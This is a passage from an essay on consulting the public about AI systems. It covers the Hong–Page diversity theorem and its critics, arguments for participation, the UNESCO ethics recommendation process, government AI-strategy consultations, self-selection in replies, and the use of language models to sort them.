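Defenders of diversity often support the argument with a much bolder result. Hong and Page (2004), in *Groups of diverse problem solvers can outperform groups of high-ability problem solvers*, imagine an organisation that tests 1,000 applicants for work on a hard problem, all of whom score between 60 and 90 per cent. They describe conditions under which 20 applicants picked at random would do better than a team of the top scorers, even though common sense favours the top scorers.

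They first ran a simulation in which problem-solvers look for a high value among 2,000 points around a circle, each with a random value between 0 and 100. Each solver follows a rule made of three numbers. With the rule (1, 4, 11), for example, the solver looks 1 place ahead, then 4, then 11, moves whenever it finds a higher value, and stops when none of the three steps leads to one. In a group, each solver starts from the point where the previous one got stuck. When the rules used numbers from 1 to 12, ten random solvers reached an average value of 94.53 and the ten individually best solvers reached 92.56. With numbers up to 20, the averages were 96.08 and 93.52. The best solvers had similar rules, so they tended to get stuck in the same places.

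However, the solvers in the random group were nearly as able as the best ones. In one run with numbers up to 12, the best solver averaged 87.3 working alone and the worst averaged 84.3.

The theorem concerns a more abstract setting, with a finite set of possible solutions, of which exactly one is best. Hong and Page assume that:

- a solver never moves to a worse solution, and gains nothing by starting again from where it stopped;
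- no solver reaches the best solution from every starting point;
- at every solution except the best, at least one solver can find an improvement;
- one solver has a higher average score than all the others.

Hong and Page consider solvers drawn at random, where the same one can be drawn more than once. They conclude that, with probability one, there are two numbers, N₁ and a larger N, such that N₁ solvers drawn this way do better together than the N₁ best solvers from a random draw of N.

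Romaniega (2023), in *Fatal errors and misuse of mathematics in the Hong-Page Theorem*, gives a small example that meets the theorem's conditions. The solutions can be pictured as four versions of a ranking tool, A to D, and the solvers as three reviewers who each try to improve the version they are given.

| Starting version | Value | Reviewer 1 ends at | Reviewer 2 ends at | Reviewer 3 ends at |
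|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1/4 | B | A | B |
| B | 1/2 | B | C | B |
| C | 3/4 | D | C | C |
| D | 1 | D | D | D |

Differences between reviewers help only when one can make progress where another is stuck. Reviewer 1 is the best individually, with an average result of 3/4 against 11/16 for each of the others, but a second copy of Reviewer 1 adds nothing because both copies get stuck at B. Reviewers 1 and 2 always reach D together. From A, for example, Reviewer 1 gets to B, Reviewer 2 gets from there to C, and Reviewer 1 then gets to D. Reviewers 1 and 3 also differ, but together they do no better than Reviewer 1 alone because neither can improve on B.

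#### Thompson's criticism

In *Does Diversity Trump Ability?* (2014), the mathematician Abigail Thompson found the theorem false as stated and trivial once corrected. It needs the further assumption that no two solutions have the same value. Otherwise, a group of solvers could go back and forth between equally good solutions without improving.

To show that the corrected theorem is trivial, Thompson assigns six solvers to the faces of a die. Fifty throws will almost certainly include all six, who together always find the best solution. Ten thousand throws will almost certainly include the best solver at least fifty times, so the "best fifty" are fifty copies of one solver, who by assumption sometimes fails. The theorem therefore compares the whole group with copies of one person, and Thompson points out that an employer could apply it only by cloning job applicants.

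Thompson also repeated Hong and Page's simulation. If diversity explained the random group's success, groups chosen to be as diverse as possible should have done even better, but they did worse than the median of 200 random groups. She attributed the success to randomness, which computer scientists have long used to improve algorithms. Hong and Page had measured diversity by counting the positions in which two rules had different numbers. Thompson remarked that one could just as well call that count "hostility" and recommend teams whose members dislike each other.

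Philosophers have defended Hong and Page on some of these points. *Diversity, Ability, and Democracy* calls Thompson's mathematical criticisms incorrect, misleading or irrelevant to the theorem's validity, but accepts that her point about randomness matters to people who use the theorem to defend democracy. *Diversity, Not Randomness, Trumps Ability* credits diversity rather than randomness and blames the dispute partly on unclear ways of measuring diversity. In *Diversity, Ability, and Expertise in Epistemic Communities*, Grim, Singer and colleagues found that the result was sensitive to how random the problem was. A replication, *Modeling cognitive diversity in group problem solving*, concludes that diversity may sometimes beat ability but that these models cannot reliably show when. Conor Mayo-Wilson seems about right in taking a modest lesson from Hong and Page, that "choose the best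 individuals" is not true by definition.

Two assumptions in Hong and Page's model fit consultation badly. The first is that solvers never make a solution worse, whereas a well-meant suggestion from an applicant or an engineer can. The second is that all solvers share one measure of value. Romaniega notes that political philosophers do not usually assume this about citizens, and it is not true of an employer and the people it rejects. Hong and Page also warn that they modelled differences in how people solve problems, which may or may not correlate with differences in race, age or gender. They add that groups with mixed identities often have more conflict and less trust.

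The argument from knowledge does not depend on Hong and Page's theorem. Hong and Page ask whether a varied group should replace the ablest one, but a vendor that consults applicants still keeps its engineers. It only needs to know whether the applicants will add enough to justify the time and money spent consulting them.

### The argument from having a say

1. Whoever makes a decision owes a part in it to the people it affects.
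2. A developer's decisions about an AI system affect people outside the team.
3. So the developer owes those people a part in its decisions.

Political theorists call the first premise the all-affected principle. Its attraction is that people have a claim to be consulted even if they have nothing useful to add. An applicant who would only repeat what forty others have already told the vendor has the same claim as they do.

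In *Enfranchising All Affected Interests, and Its Alternatives* (2007), the political philosopher Robert Goodin set out the main difficulty with the principle that everyone affected by a decision should have a say in it. Suppose an employer is choosing between ranking software and human readers, and wants to consult everyone its decision will affect. Buying the software would affect applicants with unusual CVs, while keeping human readers would affect the recruiters who will go on reading CVs every evening, so the employer cannot tell whom to ask until it has decided. Goodin's solution is to include everyone whom any of the options might affect. But the options depend on the agenda, and a different agenda might affect other people, so they need a say too. Nearly everyone then has a claim to a say in nearly every decision. Goodin accepted that the principle requires this, but it could equally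 be a reason to give the principle up.

A common fix is to give people a say in proportion to what they stand to gain or lose. Someone who may miss out on a job then gets a larger say than a customer who may get slower service because the firm hired badly. This makes the principle usable, but someone has to measure the stakes, usually the developer. The principle also does not define "a part", which could mean anything from a chance to comment to a veto.

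#### Five test cases

Job applicants are the strongest case for consulting people who are affected by an AI system but don't use it. An employer that buys hiring software can change vendors if its recruiters complain, so the vendor has a commercial reason to listen to recruiters. It has hardly any such reason to listen to applicants, who are customers of neither the vendor nor the employer.

The principle that people should have a say in what affects them applies to children too, and a school's tutoring software affects its pupils more than anyone. A ten-year-old can tell the developer that the software is confusing or makes her feel stupid, but she cannot sensibly agree to what the company may do with her records when she is thirty. Her parents can consider that for her, though some parents want closer monitoring than their children would choose. Children can therefore be consulted about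 their experience, but an adult has to give or refuse permission, and the adult's interests may differ from theirs.

Researchers used more than 49,000 workers on Amazon's Mechanical Turk, a marketplace for small online tasks, to build ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million pictures that became a standard benchmark for image recognition. Birhane and colleagues mention these workers as people who took part in AI on a huge scale with little recognition or protection. The all-affected principle gives them a strong claim to a say over pay, conditions and exposure to disturbing material, but a weaker claim over what others do with the pictures, since a worker who labels a dog may never encounter a system trained on the label. A stronger claim over those uses needs a different principle, that people keep some rights over what they help to make.

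The Māori community in New Zealand acted on something like this second principle. Over ten days in 2018, its members recorded and annotated 300 hours of speech in their language, te reo Māori. They then refused to share the recordings with companies and set rules requiring any technology built from them to directly benefit Māori.

Nobody can consult people who are not yet born, and a large enough decision may change who is born. This hardly matters for hiring software, because a later generation can discard it. The Māori community's refusal to share its language data is a harder case. Birhane and colleagues report the community's view that sharing the data would let companies with no connection to the language shape its future, and future speakers would have to live with the result. A developer cannot include those speakers in the decision, but it can avoid choices they could not reverse,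 or appoint someone to argue for them.

If a general-purpose model has a billion users, an equal say for each would be a billionth of the decision. If the developer instead drew a random sample of 1,000 users, a language community of a million users would have, on average, one member in it. In *Bringing AI Participation Down to Scale*, Ganguly and Moats (2024) discuss Democratic Inputs to AI, a set of experiments in public input that OpenAI supported. They question its assumptions, including that participation must scale up, that it must concern a single model, and that a representative public should agree on abstract principles.

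Smaller questions make the principle more manageable. A developer could ask nurses and patients in one country how the model should answer questions about medicines, and treat its use in schools separately. Maas and Moreno Inglés accept that a system with global reach makes empowerment much harder, and they favour representative groups over trying to involve everybody. But some decisions, such as whether to release the model at all, can't be divided this way, and at that scale they begin to look like decisions for a legislature. *Democratic AI is Possible. The Democracy Levels* (2024) treats democracy as a way to make the use of such power legitimate.

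### The argument from trust

1. People accept an AI system more readily if its developer has consulted them or people like them.
2. Wider acceptance of AI systems is a good thing.
3. So developers should consult people.

Evidence for the first premise comes from psychology as well as politics. In an experiment that Allan Lind, Ruth Kanfer and Christopher Earley published in 1990, students thought a procedure for setting their work targets was fairer if they could comment. This was true, though the effect was smaller, even when students commented after the experimenters had fixed the target. But the finding also means that a developer might gain acceptance by asking for comments it does not intend to use.

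Promoting acceptance is a common aim of consultation. *Publics’ views on ethical challenges of artificial intelligence* (Machado, Silva and Neiva, 2023) reviewed 64 empirical studies of what people think about AI ethics and recorded why the researchers had sought those views. In 33 studies, one motive was innovation, which includes treating the public as a source of knowledge. In 29, one motive was legitimation, which means promoting trust in AI, or acceptance of AI and of policies that support it. Researchers seldom aimed to correct past injustice. The review covers only researchers' motives, and a company with a product to sell has more to gain from acceptance than researchers do.

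The second premise is false as a general claim. If ranking software wrongly marks down disabled applicants, acceptance of the software means fewer complaints, and the fault lasts longer. Local resistance may be the best evidence that a scheme is bad, yet Sloane, Moss and colleagues (2020), in *Participation is not a Design Fix for Machine Learning*, observe that international development agencies used participation to overcome local resistance to their schemes, and that designers have used it where they expected the public to resist a product.

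One could amend the premise to "acceptance of good systems is a good thing". Consultation would then have to make people's acceptance depend on the system's quality. For instance, a vendor could show applicants' organisations the test results and let them publicly advise against the product. This would use the organisations' knowledge and give them a say, so the amended argument adds little to the other two arguments except a commercial incentive.

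### Participation as unpaid work and as show

Participation-washing means presenting people as having taken part when their contribution could not change anything. Sloane and colleagues warned machine-learning researchers against it in 2020, drawing on older examples from overseas development, corporate "co-creation" sessions and urban planning. In cities that require a participation workshop before granting a permit, for example, experts may hold one and then ignore what people said.

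A consultation is participation-washing if no answer could have changed the result. An employer that surveys applicants about a ranking tool the week after signing a five-year contract for it is probably doing this, however carefully it words the questions. But a consultation can be genuine and still change nothing, because applicants may study the tool and find no serious fault.

The other half of the criticism concerns labour. Sloane and colleagues distinguish participation as work, as consultation and as justice, by which they mean a long-term partnership that benefits both sides. They count as work many activities that few people would consider participation, such as solving the picture puzzles that websites use to keep out bots, or carrying a phone whose movements help Google Maps predict traffic. People often do this work without consent, credit or pay. Birhane and colleagues hold that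 people participate only if they know they are participating. Theirs is the better use of the word, though it doesn't weaken the complaint about pay.

Formal consultation can be unpaid work too. A small charity for blind people might hear from ten vendors in a year, each asking for an afternoon of free advice. This is harder to excuse if, as the argument from knowledge holds, the advice improves the product, because it is then worth money to the vendor. Sloane and colleagues want companies to ask for consent, let people opt out and compensate those who contribute. Payment answers most of the objection, though a charity that depends on vendors' fees may become less critical of them.

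Paying participants does not solve the problem of scale that Sloane and colleagues raise. Technology companies make money by selling a product in many places without paying to redevelop it for each one, but what people contribute in a consultation is specific to their circumstances. A vendor might consult Irish job applicants, then sell its software in Indonesia as "developed with job-seekers". The remedy is to consult again in each new setting, and Sloane and colleagues say companies must budget for this. They are less hopeful about participation as justice, which they consider almost a contradiction in terms in a profit-seeking company.

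### Who holds the power

Six of the seven people who wrote *Power to the People?* worked at Google or DeepMind, and the seventh, Abeba Birhane, worked on it as an intern at DeepMind. They support participation but worry that it can leave existing power unchanged or strengthen it. In the 1920s, for example, British colonial rule in Africa worked through local chiefs and customs. This gave it what Birhane and colleagues call a "veneer of participation" while turning those institutions into instruments of control.

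The modern cases that Birhane and colleagues discuss are less brutal. Masakhane's members ran their own project, but large companies have more computing power and could use the published data to improve commercial products, with little return to the speakers. Participation can also be too narrow to address the harm. In a Google playbook for documenting datasets, participants have set roles and tasks. Better documentation may make a vision system more accurate, which makes matters worse if the system's purpose is to target refugees. *Reconfiguring Participatory Design to Resist AI Realism* (2024) objects to participation that begins after someone has decided to use AI, and calls for people to establish ways of holding developers to account before development starts.

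Birhane and colleagues say the people who are never invited to consultations are typically the worst-off: those who read poorly, lack spare time or don't belong to the right networks. For example, an applicant with two jobs is unlikely to attend a vendor's workshop on a weekday afternoon.

The critics want participants to benefit from the work, to influence its aims and to be free to refuse, as the Māori community did. They do not conclude that developers should stop consulting people, but they argue that private participation cannot replace democratic politics, and that citizens have rights no company workshop can satisfy when a decision involves the coercive power of the state or another major public concern. This part of the criticism weakens the argument that people should have a say much more than the argument that they have useful knowledge, because an applicant with no power can still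 find a bug.

### Himmelreich against "democratizing AI"

Birhane and colleagues fear that participation will give people too little power. Himmelreich (2022), in *Against “Democratizing AI”*, opposes the demand that more people should take a larger part in more decisions about AI. He makes five objections:

1. The demand has weak grounds, because AI does not create a need for democratic legitimacy that participation would meet.
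2. It duplicates existing institutions.
3. It uses a lot of resources, which leads to injustices.
4. It is morally short-sighted, since the public has oversights of its own.
5. It is the wrong response to the injustices that prompted it.

Maas and Moreno Inglés reconstruct the first objection in more detail. Participation takes money and time and may lead to worse decisions, so it needs a justification. Coercive power, pervasive effects on people's lives, or involvement in a system of cooperation could justify it. Himmelreich argues that AI meets none of these conditions. It coerces people only in areas where the state already did so, such as the courts, and the pervasive effects come from the social structures around it.

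Supporters of consultation reply that people in modern societies cannot opt out of AI, because hospitals, banks and courts have all built it into their work. They also argue that a system's effects cannot be separated from society's, since somebody chose, for example, which definition of fairness to build in. The second reply is good, because two vendors' systems could be used in the same unequal labour market and reject different people because they defined fairness differently. The first does not by itself show that people should be consulted. People cannot opt out of mains electricity either, and most are content to leave its safety to inspectors and ordinary law.

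Participation is more redundant in some countries and for some systems than for others. The AI Act does not require an ordinary private employer in the EU to consult job applicants about ranking software, so consulting them would duplicate little that the Act already requires. Himmelreich concludes that AI should become more democratic through the administrative and executive parts of government, not through broader and deeper participation, so he would presumably prefer public authorities to address this gap. A labour inspectorate that answers to elected politicians and has the power to examine ranking software would fit his proposal, and it might help applicants more than a vendor's workshop.

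*The urban right to AI* (2026), which concerns AI in public spaces, replies to the objections about cost and competence. It argues that cities already pay for consultation on roads and buildings, and could spend on AI consultation in proportion to the risk. Residents would decide on aims, limits and acceptable risks, and leave the technical settings to experts. It adds that any cost comparison should include the cost of repairing a harmful system. This last reply holds only if consultation prevents some of the harm, so it depends on the argument from knowledge. *Don't Give Up on Democratizing AI for the Wrong Reasons* (Zimmermann, Zeppa and colleagues, 2025) goes further and classifies eight common sceptical arguments as misconceptions, though it grants that democratization may have real drawbacks.

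The democratization Himmelreich criticizes also goes further than most consultation. Few of the frameworks require anything like broad, direct public control, and a vendor that pays eight disabled applicants to try its software is not democratizing AI in his sense. His objections are strongest for a model with a billion users, where participation would be both expensive and superficial.

### Capture by organised interests

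An employers' association may have a lawyer who answers every government consultation on hiring software. Job applicants have no such lawyer, and each loses only a little from a bad rule, often without knowing it. An open consultation can therefore reflect the views of those with the most to gain and the staff to respond. Policymakers have tended to overlook this problem. *Framing governance for a contested emerging technology* (Ulnicane, Knight and colleagues, 2021) analysed 49 AI policy documents from 2016 to 2018, written by governments, international organisations, consultancies and others in the EU and the United States. The documents express high hopes that public engagement will remedy inequality and lack of diversity, but are not specific about the risk of capture by vested interests or the difficulty of reaching consensus.

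Community groups are also open to capture. *The urban right to AI* warns that local deliberation could reproduce exclusion, for example when established residents speak for a neighbourhood and its newest tenants do not attend. It recommends explicit rules for the process and help for inexperienced participants. Organisers can also publish who took part and who funded them, pay weaker groups to prepare a response, or choose participants by lottery so that turning up in numbers gives no advantage.

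None of these measures stops the employers' association from lobbying the minister privately, but it could do that without any consultation. A published consultation at least lets a disability organisation read the association's submission and answer it.

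## Open public consultation

An open consultation is a call for comments that anyone may answer, so the respondents select themselves. It is probably the cheapest of the five methods, because the organiser needs little more than a document, a web page and staff to read the replies.

Suppose a labour ministry wants to regulate software that ranks job applicants. Its officials publish a draft with questions for the public and a deadline for replies. They sort the replies by respondent and subject, revise the draft, and publish a list of the suggestions they adopted and their reasons for rejecting the others.

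Governments differ in what they show people at the start of a consultation. Aaronson and Zable (2023), in *Missing Persons*, compared how governments consulted citizens on national AI strategies. Norway simply invited submissions, while Australia issued a discussion paper with questions. Chile, Italy, Poland and Uruguay provided a draft. India, Indonesia, Jordan and Peru asked for comments after releasing the finished strategy, when replies could affect only a later edition. Consulting early leaves more decisions open, but most people find it easier to object to a specific clause than to write a submission from scratch.

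The wording of the questions also affects the answers. A ministry that asks how software can speed up recruitment will hear less about unfair rejections than one that asks when, if ever, an employer should rank people by software. Respondents also need some background, but Aaronson and Zable found that governments usually supplied principles and objectives and seldom explained how AI might affect people's daily lives.

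Comment periods averaged about a month, though Brazil allowed three months and some countries only two weeks. A trade association with a policy department can respond within two weeks, but a small charity may take that long to learn about the consultation.

Few organisers give a proper response to the submissions they receive. *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025) includes a good example of one. Its working group put a draft online in March 2025 and received over 60 submissions, with academia, industry and civil society each sending at least a quarter. The final version summarises the feedback and explains how the group used it. Respondents can look for their own points, but because the report does not attribute comments to individual respondents, outsiders cannot tell whether companies got more of what they wanted than charities did.

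Organisers who publish consultation replies must balance openness against privacy. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (2026), a study of how public comments bring evidence to regulators, names organisations but withholds data that would identify private individuals. If a ministry did the same, a rejected job applicant might describe her experience without worrying that her next employer will read it.

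### How UNESCO wrote its recommendation

UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, developed its *Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* through an expert panel, an open consultation and a negotiation between governments. Its member states commissioned the Recommendation in November 2019 and adopted it two years later.

In March 2020 the Director-General appointed 24 independent experts from all of UNESCO's regions. They worked online for six weeks because of the pandemic. According to UNESCO's *Ethics of artificial intelligence*, a history of the process, more than 40 observers from governments and intergovernmental bodies attended discussions in April and sent written comments. Some governments could therefore comment before the public saw anything. The experts finished their first version in May, and UNESCO (2020) stated in it that they would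 keep revising until September in response to the consultation.

The consultation had three parts:

- an online call for comments, which received more than 800 responses;
- regional and subregional meetings held online, with more than 500 participants;
- workshops run by partner organisations, some of them for ordinary citizens, with about 500 participants.

These totals come from UNESCO's *First Draft of the Recommendation on the Ethics of Artificial Intelligence* (2020), which also counts more than 50,000 comments on the text. If nobody took part twice, that is about 28 comments per response or participant, so many people must have read the draft closely. They had little time to do so, as the online call opened on 15 July and closed on 31 July, according to The Business Standard's *Unesco starts global online public consultation on ethics of artificial intelligence*.

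Less is known about who took part. IFACCA (2020), an international federation of arts councils, passed on UNESCO's own summary, which mentions experts from 155 countries, members of the public, UN agencies, Google, Facebook, Microsoft, Stanford University and the Chinese Academy of Sciences. The summary shows a wide geographical reach, but not how many of the 800 online responses came from companies or from people with no professional interest in AI.

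The experts began reviewing the feedback in mid-August and finished the new draft on 7 September. If they had divided 50,000 comments equally, each would have had to read about 2,100 in about three weeks. They presumably relied heavily on summaries, so whoever sorted the comments considerably influenced what the experts noticed. UNESCO reports that the text "evolved substantively" after the consultation, but its account does not link particular changes to particular comments.

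#### The negotiation between states

Governments received the new draft in September 2020 and had until the end of December to comment. UNESCO's *Final Report by the Rapporteur of the Intergovernmental Meeting* (2021) records that 48 member states and two observers sent comments, which UNESCO's staff worked into the text in January and February 2021. Around 300 participants, representing 102 states and 49 observers, then met online in April. They covered so little of the text in five days that they arranged extra consultations in June, before a second formal session.

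In those extra consultations, delegates discussed over 300 amendments to 108 paragraphs in a little more than 40 hours, or about eight minutes per amendment. Every country could explain its position, an opportunity not given to members of the public who had sent comments the previous July. The rapporteur also recorded objections by country, so readers can see that Singapore worried about a clause on sharing code and that Japan did not want to rule out future discussion of legal personality for AI.

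Several changes weakened the text. The delegates still described privacy as a right, but no longer described access to information or being told about algorithmic processing that way. At Russia's request, they added that states would apply the recommendation "on a voluntary basis". The September draft had suggested that ethical standards and international law could help in "harmonizing AI-related legal norms across the globe". The delegates replaced "harmonizing" with "developing" because nobody had an international mandate to harmonise such laws.

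They resisted other changes. Russia objected to the term "gender diversity", and Russia and Iran objected to a reference to the precedence of human rights, but the majority kept the term and the reference. It also kept the protection of whistle-blowers and the statement that AI systems should not have legal personality. *Compromise in multilateral negotiations and the global regulation of artificial intelligence* (Natorski, 2024) describes intense negotiation over every detail of the document. Outsiders had only a small part in the negotiations. The rapporteur mentions one speech by a non-governmental observer, an association of university teachers that wanted more direct support for teachers, but does not mention any resulting amendment.

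#### One respondent's requests

Global Partners Digital (GPD), an organisation that works on human rights and digital policy, answered the 2020 consultation and asked for stronger language on human rights. In *UNESCO's Draft Recommendation on ethics and AI* (April 2021), GPD called the latest draft "certainly an improvement" but still had several objections.

GPD wanted the recommendation to build on human rights law instead of treating undefined ethical values as a supplement to it. In June the delegates insisted on a clear hierarchy with human rights law at the top, which met much of this objection. GPD also wanted to delete vague terms such as "quality of life" and "just" societies, but the delegates kept both. The draft required a human to make the final decision only in matters of life and death, and GPD wanted to extend this to every decision that seriously affects someone's rights,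 such as a criminal sentence. The adopted text goes about halfway, extending the requirement to decisions that are irreversible or hard to reverse.

None of this proves that GPD changed anything, because governments had also commented on the draft by April 2021, and some may have wanted the same things. To separate the public's influence from that of governments, UNESCO would have had to publish each change with the comments that prompted it.

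### How often framework writers consult the public

UNESCO consulted far more widely than most. Of 47 major AI ethics documents issued by governments, companies and other bodies by 2020, only 38 per cent reported engaging stakeholders, and 9 per cent involved citizens. Private companies were the least likely to engage anyone. Only 15 per cent of the documents explained how their writers reached their ethical positions.

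These figures come from a content analysis of the documents, so they measure only the engagement that the writers disclosed. A company that held workshops but didn't mention them would be counted as having held none. The analysis also classed some joint initiatives as having no stakeholder engagement, because only their internal committees had done the drafting.

The documents developed with stakeholder engagement gave more comprehensive guidance that was easier to apply, possibly because outsiders asked awkward practical questions. But a body with two years and a permanent staff can both run a consultation and write a detailed text, so the association is weak evidence that consultation improved the guidance.

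Aaronson and Zable looked at governments only. They started from 68 countries and the European Union, searched official websites, contacted some of the responsible agencies, and used 14 indicators to record how each government had consulted people and what it did with their comments. As of October 2022:

- 43 of the 69 had an AI strategy;
- 18 had tried to engage citizens in developing it;
- 13 had issued an open invitation to comment;
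- 4 gave evidence that comments had affected the strategy.

The four consultations that led to a documented change were those of Chile, Germany, the United States and Uruguay. Germany had invited only organisations, so just three of the thirteen open calls led to such a change. The evidence for Germany is also thin, because its government summarised the comments at length but did not state how it had used them. In Uruguay, an official answered each comment on the consultation website and described how the government would take it into account. The United States added a new part to its strategy, on cooperation between government and business.

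Of the 18 countries Aaronson and Zable assessed, Chile did the most to consult the public. A committee of experts began the work, and the government then published an outline, held regional round tables and webinars, let people organise their own workshops, and finally opened a formal consultation. Officials added several objectives as a result, including one on regulating personal data. Aaronson and Zable placed only Chile at "involve", the third of five levels on the IAP2 scale. Seven countries did not reach the first level, "inform".

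The study acknowledges that its countries are not a representative sample, and it leaves out countries such as Colombia that had several policy documents instead of one strategy. It relies mainly on public information, which can disappear, and Uruguay took its consultation website down during the research. A government that changed its strategy after reading the comments, but never announced this, would look unresponsive in the data. The study is therefore better evidence that governments tell respondents little than that they make little use of the comments.

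### Who answers

Published counts vary enormously, both in the number of replies and in who sent them.

| Call | Replies | Who sent them | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| United States, AI strategy (comments from 2018) | 46 | Businesses 37%, professional associations 30%, individuals 9% | Aaronson and Zable |
| Norway, AI strategy | 51 | Professional associations 26%, business 21%, government 21%, individuals 4% | Aaronson and Zable |
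| Ireland, AI strategy | 85 | Academia 46%, business 16%, general public 14% | Aaronson and Zable |
| Chile, AI strategy | 209 | Individuals 86% | Aaronson and Zable |
| United Kingdom, survey for AI strategy | 413 | Industry 44%, academia 32%, public sector 15% | Aaronson and Zable |

In Norway, the 4 per cent share of individuals amounted to two people. Even a high share of individuals does not necessarily mean the general public took part, because an AI researcher who replies in her own name also counts as an individual.

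*Lost in Translation* (2025) counted the respondents to government calls for comment on AI in three countries. In Australia, 161 individuals sent 36 per cent of the replies, firms sent 24 per cent and non-profit organisations sent 14 per cent. Individuals sent 74 per cent of the replies in one of the other countries and 1.4 per cent, a single person, in the other. The study attributes these differences to how each government publicised and designed its call, and to each country's particular concerns about AI.

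#### The US action plan

The White House (2025) asked for ideas for its AI Action Plan and listed academia, industry groups, companies and state, local and tribal governments among the interested parties. NITRD, a federal office that coordinates computing research, published 10,068 responses after the call closed on 15 March 2025. Private citizens were not on the White House's list, but they sent 9,313 of the responses, or about 93 per cent, according to IFP, a think tank in Washington. IAPP, an association of privacy professionals, reported that about 755 came from companies, non-profits, public bodies and professional associations.

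The number of replies had grown more than two-hundredfold since 2018, when the government received only 46. But IFP found that around 40 per cent of the individuals were anonymous or used an obvious pseudonym, and that over 90 per cent of their comments were extremely short. A short comment can still be useful if, unlike "stop AI", it gives a regulator something to investigate, such as "Your software rejected me in four minutes at 2 a.m."

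Organisations get more attention from researchers because their submissions are longer. *The People Have Spoken*, by Carvão, Yashiro and Jeloka, analyses submissions from technology companies, venture capital firms, universities and civil society groups, although these organisations sent fewer than one in thirteen of the replies.

#### Canada and the EU

Canada's government held a "national sprint" to collect comments on its new AI strategy, allowing only the month of October 2025. More than 11,000 people replied, or roughly one adult in 3,000. Civil society groups and academics protested in an open letter that the time was too short, that the questions leaned towards economic benefits and that industry had too much weight in the task force advising the minister. In early 2026 some of the critics opened their own "People's Consultation on AI". Their complaint about time is hard to dismiss,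 because an organisation that represents, say, disabled workers has to ask its members before it can speak for them. The large number of replies shows that many people could answer a web survey in a month, which takes less preparation.

In July 2024 the European Commission began drawing up a code of practice for general-purpose AI with an open call for comments, which received about 430 submissions. Developers of large models can sign the code to help show that they comply with the AI Act. Independent experts then led the drafting, and nearly 1,000 registered participants could comment on successive drafts, with about two weeks for the first, until the final version appeared in July 2025. Model developers also had separate workshops with the experts, and Corporate Europe Observatory, which monitors lobbying, objected that this gave them privileged access. The Commission could reasonably answer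 that a voluntary code is useless if no developer signs it. That is a good reason to ask developers what they can do, but it also lets them threaten not to sign, which charities cannot do.

### Self-selection

Suppose a rule on hiring software affects 1,000 firms and 1,000,000 job applicants. A fifth of the firms respond to the consultation, but only one in 10,000 applicants does.

| Group | Size | Response rate | Replies | Share of replies |
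|---|---|---|---|---|
| Firms | 1,000 | 20% | 200 | 67% |
| Applicants | 1,000,000 | 0.01% | 100 | 33% |

Firms make up about 0.1 per cent of those affected but send two thirds of the replies, even though nobody has cheated and the ministry has not excluded anyone. The response rate for applicants is not unrealistically low, since only about one adult in 28,000 replied to the American consultation of 2025.

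Unequal stakes and staffing explain part of the gap. An applicant can also expect her reply to make little difference. Aaronson and Zable draw on the economist Mancur Olson, who argued that this makes it rational for most citizens to stay ignorant about public affairs. Citizens are more likely to be heard through an organisation they joined because of a particular concern, such as a trade union or a patients' society, but these organisations face obstacles too. Globethics, a network that promotes ethics in higher education, surveyed civil society and university networks about AI governance. The preliminary results point to a lack of technical expertise, money and awareness of opportunities to take part.

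Individuals select themselves as well. If 10,000 of the million applicants were furious with ranking software and 0.9 per cent of them replied, they would send 90 replies. If one in 100,000 of the other 990,000 replied, they would add about ten. Nine tenths of the applicants who wrote to the ministry would then be furious, compared with 1 per cent of all applicants. The American case shows that individuals can greatly outnumber organisations, but those 9,313 people may not have thought like the rest of the country.

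An open consultation is almost useless for measuring opinion, but it can work well for finding faults and arguments, even when the replies are lopsided. If one blind applicant explains that the software cannot read her CV, the organiser has learned of a fault, however many firms say they are satisfied. The US government advises people who comment on regulations that the process is not a vote. Organisers sometimes forget this when they announce that "most respondents" supported a proposal.

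Self-selection does more damage when nobody from a group replies at all. If blind applicants never hear of the consultation, reading the other replies carefully will not reveal what they would have written.

### Remedies

Better outreach can make the replies more balanced. If the labour ministry raised the response rate among applicants from 0.01 to 0.05 per cent, it would receive 500 replies from them, and the firms' share would fall from 67 to 29 per cent. Job centres, unions and disability organisations could pass on the invitation. Aaronson and Zable cite OECD advice to use advertising, short videos and partnerships with schools or civil society groups, and suggest paying people to take part, as survey firms sometimes do. Most of the governments they studied relied on websites and emailed surveys. However, outreach can introduce its own bias if the ministry works only with organisations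 it expects to agree with it.

Translation matters most for international frameworks, but it also matters within countries. Most of the governments in *Missing Persons* provided information only in the national language. The Latin American organisation Derechos Digitales has recommended translating the material into local languages and holding in-person meetings for disabled people and remote communities. Translation helps people take part only if the organiser can also read replies in those languages. UNESCO's regional meetings and partner workshops were another way to reach people who would not fill in an online form, and together they had more participants than the online call had responses.

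Weighting the replies can correct for measured differences between groups, but not for differences between people who reply and people who do not. To make the 300 replies match the sizes of the two groups, a statistician would count each applicant's reply 2,000 times as heavily as each firm's. The applicants who wrote, including the 90 who were furious, would then dominate the result. Weighting makes even less sense for arguments, because the merit of an objection does not depend on how many people raised it. It is simpler to report each group's replies separately, without adding them up. An organiser that wants to know what the population thinks should draw a random sample.

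### Using AI to read the replies

A careful official might take ten minutes to read and classify a reply, so 10,068 replies would take about 1,700 hours, or roughly a year of full-time work. Language models can do a first sorting in hours. IFP used AI to extract recommendations from all the American responses and put them in a searchable database, where policymakers can look up proposals by subject. Canada's government also used language models to sort and summarise the replies to its October 2025 consultation.

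This makes large consultations affordable, and it may be fairer than the usual practice, where tired staff read the long submissions from well-known organisations and skim the rest. But a summary organised by frequency can omit problems that only a few people report, which open consultations are best at finding. If a ministry asks a model for every theme that appears in at least 1 per cent of 10,000 replies, the summary will leave out a fault that only five screen-reader users describe, because the threshold is 100 replies.

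The ministry can reduce this risk by asking separately for rare but specific complaints, and by linking every statement in the summary to the replies behind it. Staff should also check a random sample by hand. If they read 300 replies and find no misclassifications, they can be about 95 per cent confident that the model's overall error rate is below 1 per cent. The error rate could still be high for a small group, such as people who write in a minority language, so staff would need to check extra replies from that group.

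AI also makes it easier to send comments. A company or campaign could generate thousands of differently worded letters, which are harder to recognise than identical form letters. Officials who count replies would have to work out which ones came from real people. This would be less of a problem for officials who look for new facts and arguments, because the reworded letters would repeat the same argument.

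## Expert panels

An expert panel is a group that an organiser picks for professional or scholarly knowledge and asks to draft, advise on or rate proposals. Nobody can dominate a panel by sending in the most replies, as can happen in an open consultation. But whoever appoints the members can bias the result by choosing who takes part. A labour ministry that wants rules for software that ranks job applicants might appoint an employment lawyer, a statistician, an occupational psychologist and a specialist in accessible software. If it replaced the last two with engineers from two vendors, the panel would still consist of experts, but the rules would probably be different.

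Four kinds of panel are common in AI ethics:

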